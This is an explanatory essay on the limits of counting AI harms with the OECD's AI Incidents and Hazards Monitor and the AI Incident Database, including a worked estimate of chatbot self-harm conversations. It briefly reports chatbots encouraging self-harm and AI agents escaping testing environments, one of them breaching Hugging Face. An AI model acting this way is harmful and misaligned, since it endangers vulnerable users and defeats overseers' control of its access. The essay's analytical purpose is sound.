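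For case studies, the AIID is usually better. It groups the articles about each incident under one permanent number, and the download includes their full text. The editors also keep adding to old cases, which matters when AI's role in an event emerges late, as with a knife attack on three children in Zürich in October 2024. The AIID added the attack in September 2026, when press coverage of the indictment reported that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it.

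Neither database's total is suitable for measuring a trend. For a narrow question, it makes sense to search both, clean the results and merge them into a minimum count. Plotting the two sources separately before merging them helps, because a jump in only one may come from how that database is compiled, such as an editor's research project at the AIID or a software change at AIM.

AIM is the better first source for events outside the English-speaking world. Its September page included cases from Argentina, Brazil, Spain and Taiwan, and nobody had to choose to search those countries. The AIID may have deeper coverage of places its editors have chosen to search. In the roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton describes concentrated searches of the Balkan press, which found fake medical advertisements in Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Kosovo, some of them two or three years old. If the editors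 have not searched a country, readers can infer very little about what has happened there from a lack of AIID entries.

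## From a count of entries to a claim about harm

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the OECD's own analysis of AIM, sorts media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. The share is growing for some themes and shrinking for others, while the rest attract attention intermittently.

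Shares are less sensitive than totals to changes in how AIM records events. If a software change makes AIM record twice as many events of every kind, the total doubles but the shares stay the same. However, because shares must add up to 100%, a theme's share can fall while its number of cases rises. Suppose AIM records 20 privacy cases among 100 entries in one year and 30 among 200 in the next. Privacy's share falls from 20% to 15%, although the number of cases grows by half. A theme in the OECD's declining group therefore makes up a smaller share of the news coverage than before, but the harm it describes may still be growing.

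### Is the share of AI news falling?

The OECD also compares incidents and hazards with AI news as a whole, and has described the result in two ways. On AIM's front page, it says that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". In January 2026, the OECD (2026) told AAAI, a large AI research conference, that the volume of reported incidents was increasing while their share of AI-related events "remains stable". The two statements could both be true if they cover different periods, but the OECD doesn't say which period either one covers.

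The front-page sentence may also be out of date. Its wording was the same in February, May, September and December 2026, while AIM's growth sped up. The OECD showed about 13,664 entries on 27 February and about 14,783 on 9 May, an increase of 16 a day. In late November and early December, the increase was about 28 a day. The share could have fallen over those months only if AI news as a whole grew by more than three quarters. That could have happened, though the OECD still puts the number of AI events it analyses at about 1,000 a day. Relabelling old entries may also have added to the total.

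The share is useful because newspapers that write more about AI in general will also write more about AI harm. But its denominator is news coverage, while the harm comes from AI systems in use. A year with many stories about product launches and the stock market lowers the share even if AI harms just as many people.

### What a raw count mixes together

Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count combines: how likely people are to notice and report a harm, how much people use AI (the exposure), and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. AIM's duplicates add a fourth, so the count is roughly a product:

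*entries = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported × entries per reported harm*

Doubling any one of these doubles the count. Exposure has grown a great deal. The OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. If incidents at firms had grown in proportion, their number would have more than doubled without any system becoming more dangerous.

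The share of harms reported depends partly on what interests journalists. An analysis of articles in the AI Incident Database found that robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent topics from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of self-driving cars then grew rapidly while coverage of robot incidents declined, and the analysis suggests that journalists' focus may have shifted. A reader who treated the number of articles as a measure of harm would have concluded that robots had become much safer.

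Official warnings and reports also add to the count. The OECD's AIM entry *Global Regulators Warn of Risks from Agentic AI in Finance* (2026) records a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its entry *EU Report Warns of AI-Driven Online Harms to Children* (2026) records a European Commission report. This can become circular if a regulator publishes a warning, newspapers cover it, AIM adds an entry, and another regulator cites AIM's higher total as a reason for concern.

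Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and AIM grew over the same years. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both databases depend mainly on the press, and a surge of media interest would raise both counts.

### How harms drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a six-stage funnel. The examples here illustrate how a harm could be lost at each stage.

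| Stage | What has to happen | How a harm drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | A job applicant never learns that software ranked her last |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises AI's role | A fraud victim thinks the cloned voice was real |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The company deletes its logs after 30 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The company settles privately |
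| Capture | The database picks up the report | The article has no AI tag in Event Registry |
| Scope | The report fits the definition | A language model classifies it as unrelated |

Losses at these stages compound. If each case of one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each stage, 53% of cases reach the database, compared with fewer than 5% for a kind with a 60% chance. Even if the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about eleven cases of the first for every case of the second.

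The monitor is most likely to record harms that are sudden, dramatic and obviously connected to AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to complain, such as a fatal robotaxi crash. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

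Fraud gives some idea of how many cases go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues cite survey research from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Even victims who complain often have no way to tell whether AI was used. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI, but fraudsters probably used it in many of the others.

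Serious incidents at AI companies can also stay hidden. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of recent break-outs by AI agents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. In one case, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

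Some harms never take the form of an incident. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database, excludes harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Labour statistics or surveys would be more useful for measuring such harms, since better news monitoring would not capture them.

### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a rate of harm from database entries. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where American users sought support, and compared 2024 with 2025.

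One study looked for recorded cases in the AI Incident Database and then in AIM, where it filtered for US incidents that involved chatbots or content generation and led to death, injury or psychological harm. Cleaning reduced AIM's 77 matches for 2025 to three individual cases and its eight matches for 2024 to one.

So few cases cannot support a rate, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure and harm from other data:

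1. **Users.** ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. They took 18% of these as American and scaled up for other chatbots using shares of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly users in the United States at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. **Conversations at risk.** OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to all chatbots gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
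3. **Harmful responses.** From OpenAI's published test results, they estimated that 60% of ChatGPT's responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these percentages month by month gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
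| Individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations at risk | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but total harm grew by a factor of 1.7 because many more people used them. The number of AIM entries rose nearly tenfold. Extra coverage, duplicates and composite narratives probably explain much of the remaining factor of almost six, although AIM entries also tend to involve physical self-harm, which is much rarer than a bad response.

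#### How far to trust the estimates

The totals are less certain than the direction of the rate. OpenAI's percentages came from "challenging" conversations, in which models presumably do worse than usual, so 2.4 million and 4 million may both be too high. An error that affects both years equally does not change the trend. For example, if the true share of users at risk were 0.3%, every total would double and the rates would stay the same.

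Errors that differ between the years matter more. The 60% for early 2024 is an extrapolation, because no figures were available for the models that preceded GPT-4o. The estimate also applies OpenAI's results to every other chatbot, even though OpenAI's share of users was shrinking. If rivals had handled 40% of the conversations in 2025 and had not improved at all, the overall rate would have been about 44%, still well below 60%, and the number of harmful conversations would have been about 5.3 million. The overall rate therefore falls even under this assumption, but the conclusion could still be wrong for a particular group. For example, the estimate does not separate out teenagers, who are heavy users of companion apps such as Character.AI and are involved in many of the best-known suicide cases.

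The annual totals also obscure a sharp reversal in 2025. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the same assumptions imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, despite a sevenfold rise in users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period. The December figure would have mattered more than the annual one to a regulator deciding what to do in 2026.

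They label the overall pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure is falling, and give this label a weight of 58.6%. "Unclassifiable" gets 31.6%, and "escalating", in which both rise, gets 9.8%. To calculate the weights, they assumed, as a rough judgement, that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from these ranges and counted how often each pattern appeared.

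Mengesha and colleagues move weight to "unclassifiable" when the random draws disagree about the direction of a trend, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell. Without that adjustment, the same inputs would give "mitigating" about 82%.

#### When companies have to report

The calculation is much firmer for self-driving cars, because American rules require companies to report certain crashes, so nobody has to guess how many the press missed. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them about property damage. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. Several companies may report the same crash, and the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from Waymo's announcements.

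Deliberate misuse may have no usable denominator. Fraudsters, for example, do not report how many people they try to deceive. Mengesha and colleagues labelled deepfake investment scams "unclassifiable" even though complaints and losses from investment fraud had risen.

### Does a noisy count still give a minimum?

Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases as a "hard lower bound", since the true amount of harm cannot be smaller than the amount on record. They know that AIM counts some incidents more than once, but they argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm.

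Treating 77 as a minimum assumes that underreporting outweighs overcounting. That assumption looks safe for harmful chatbot conversations, because 77 is tiny compared with 4 million. It is much less safe for deaths and injuries, because after cleaning, the 77 entries contained three cases with four victims. The true number of victims may well exceed 77, but the entries are not evidence that it does.

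The assumption that underreporting offsets duplicate entries is weakest for rare events that every newspaper covers. Suppose that robotaxis kill two people in a year, and that each death leads to an investigation, a lawsuit and a recall. AIM could hold eight entries if each death and each later event gets its own. Underreporting would not offset the six extra entries, because the press covered both deaths.

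I would therefore call an AIM count a minimum only after somebody has removed the duplicates, composite narratives and entries without harm. Even then, it is a minimum for *reported* harm, because many self-harm entries rest on lawsuits, and a court could decide that the chatbot was not responsible.

Minimums are also weak evidence of trends. One known case in 2024 and three in 2025 could reflect a rise in the true number, but the true number could also have fallen if journalists became more likely to report such cases.

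### How people use AIM's figures

The programme for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2024* (2024) cited AIM for a "sharp increase since 2022" in incidents and hazards reported by reputable media. This wording is careful because it describes media reports, and it does not support a claim that AI harm increased sharply. The programme also leaves out these reports' share of all AI news, which would have made the increase look less dramatic.

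Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, an article on a financial news site, goes further. It reports that incidents rose from about 50 a month in early 2020 to over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026, and calls this a "growing threat". Nearly 500 a month is about 16 a day, which matches the rate at which AIM grew in early 2026 when hazards are counted, so the figure seems to include warnings about harm that had not happened. The series also spans the November 2024 change of method.

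Growth in AI use weakens the argument further. Between early 2024 and January 2026, the monthly count rose about two and a half times, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose about sixfold in almost the same period. ChatGPT is only a rough guide to AI use as a whole, but the comparison shows why a rising count is poor evidence of rising risk per user. The figures do support the claim that AIM contains far more entries per month than it would have in 2020.

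The OECD's December 2026 blog post on uncertainty uses AIM more safely. It links to a single entry to document that AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had escaped their testing environments. Readers can check this claim against the entry's articles, and the argument doesn't depend on how many entries AIM has. The post also argues that historical evidence is too limited to estimate the probability of many AI risks with confidence.

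### How to cite a count

A citation should list the filters used, so that someone else can repeat the search. The OECD offers filters for date, country, industry, harm type, affected stakeholders, the AI system's task and several other labels, and changing any of them can change the result. The citation should also include whether the number covers incidents, hazards or both. On 26 February 2026, AIM had two entries about South Korea's efforts to stop AI-generated fake news before local elections. One was labelled a hazard and the other an incident, so a search for incidents alone would have found only one of them.

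For the self-harm case, a good citation would be:

In spring 2026, a search of the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor for 2025 US incidents involving chatbots or content generation and death, injury or psychological harm found 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm. Removing duplicates and composite narratives left three individual cases. The press therefore reported at least three such cases, but this count does not show how common such harm is or whether the risk per user is rising.

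Anyone citing a new search should give the exact day it was run, because AIM's contents change. In a speech or a headline, "the press reported at least three US cases in 2025" is short enough and still accurate.
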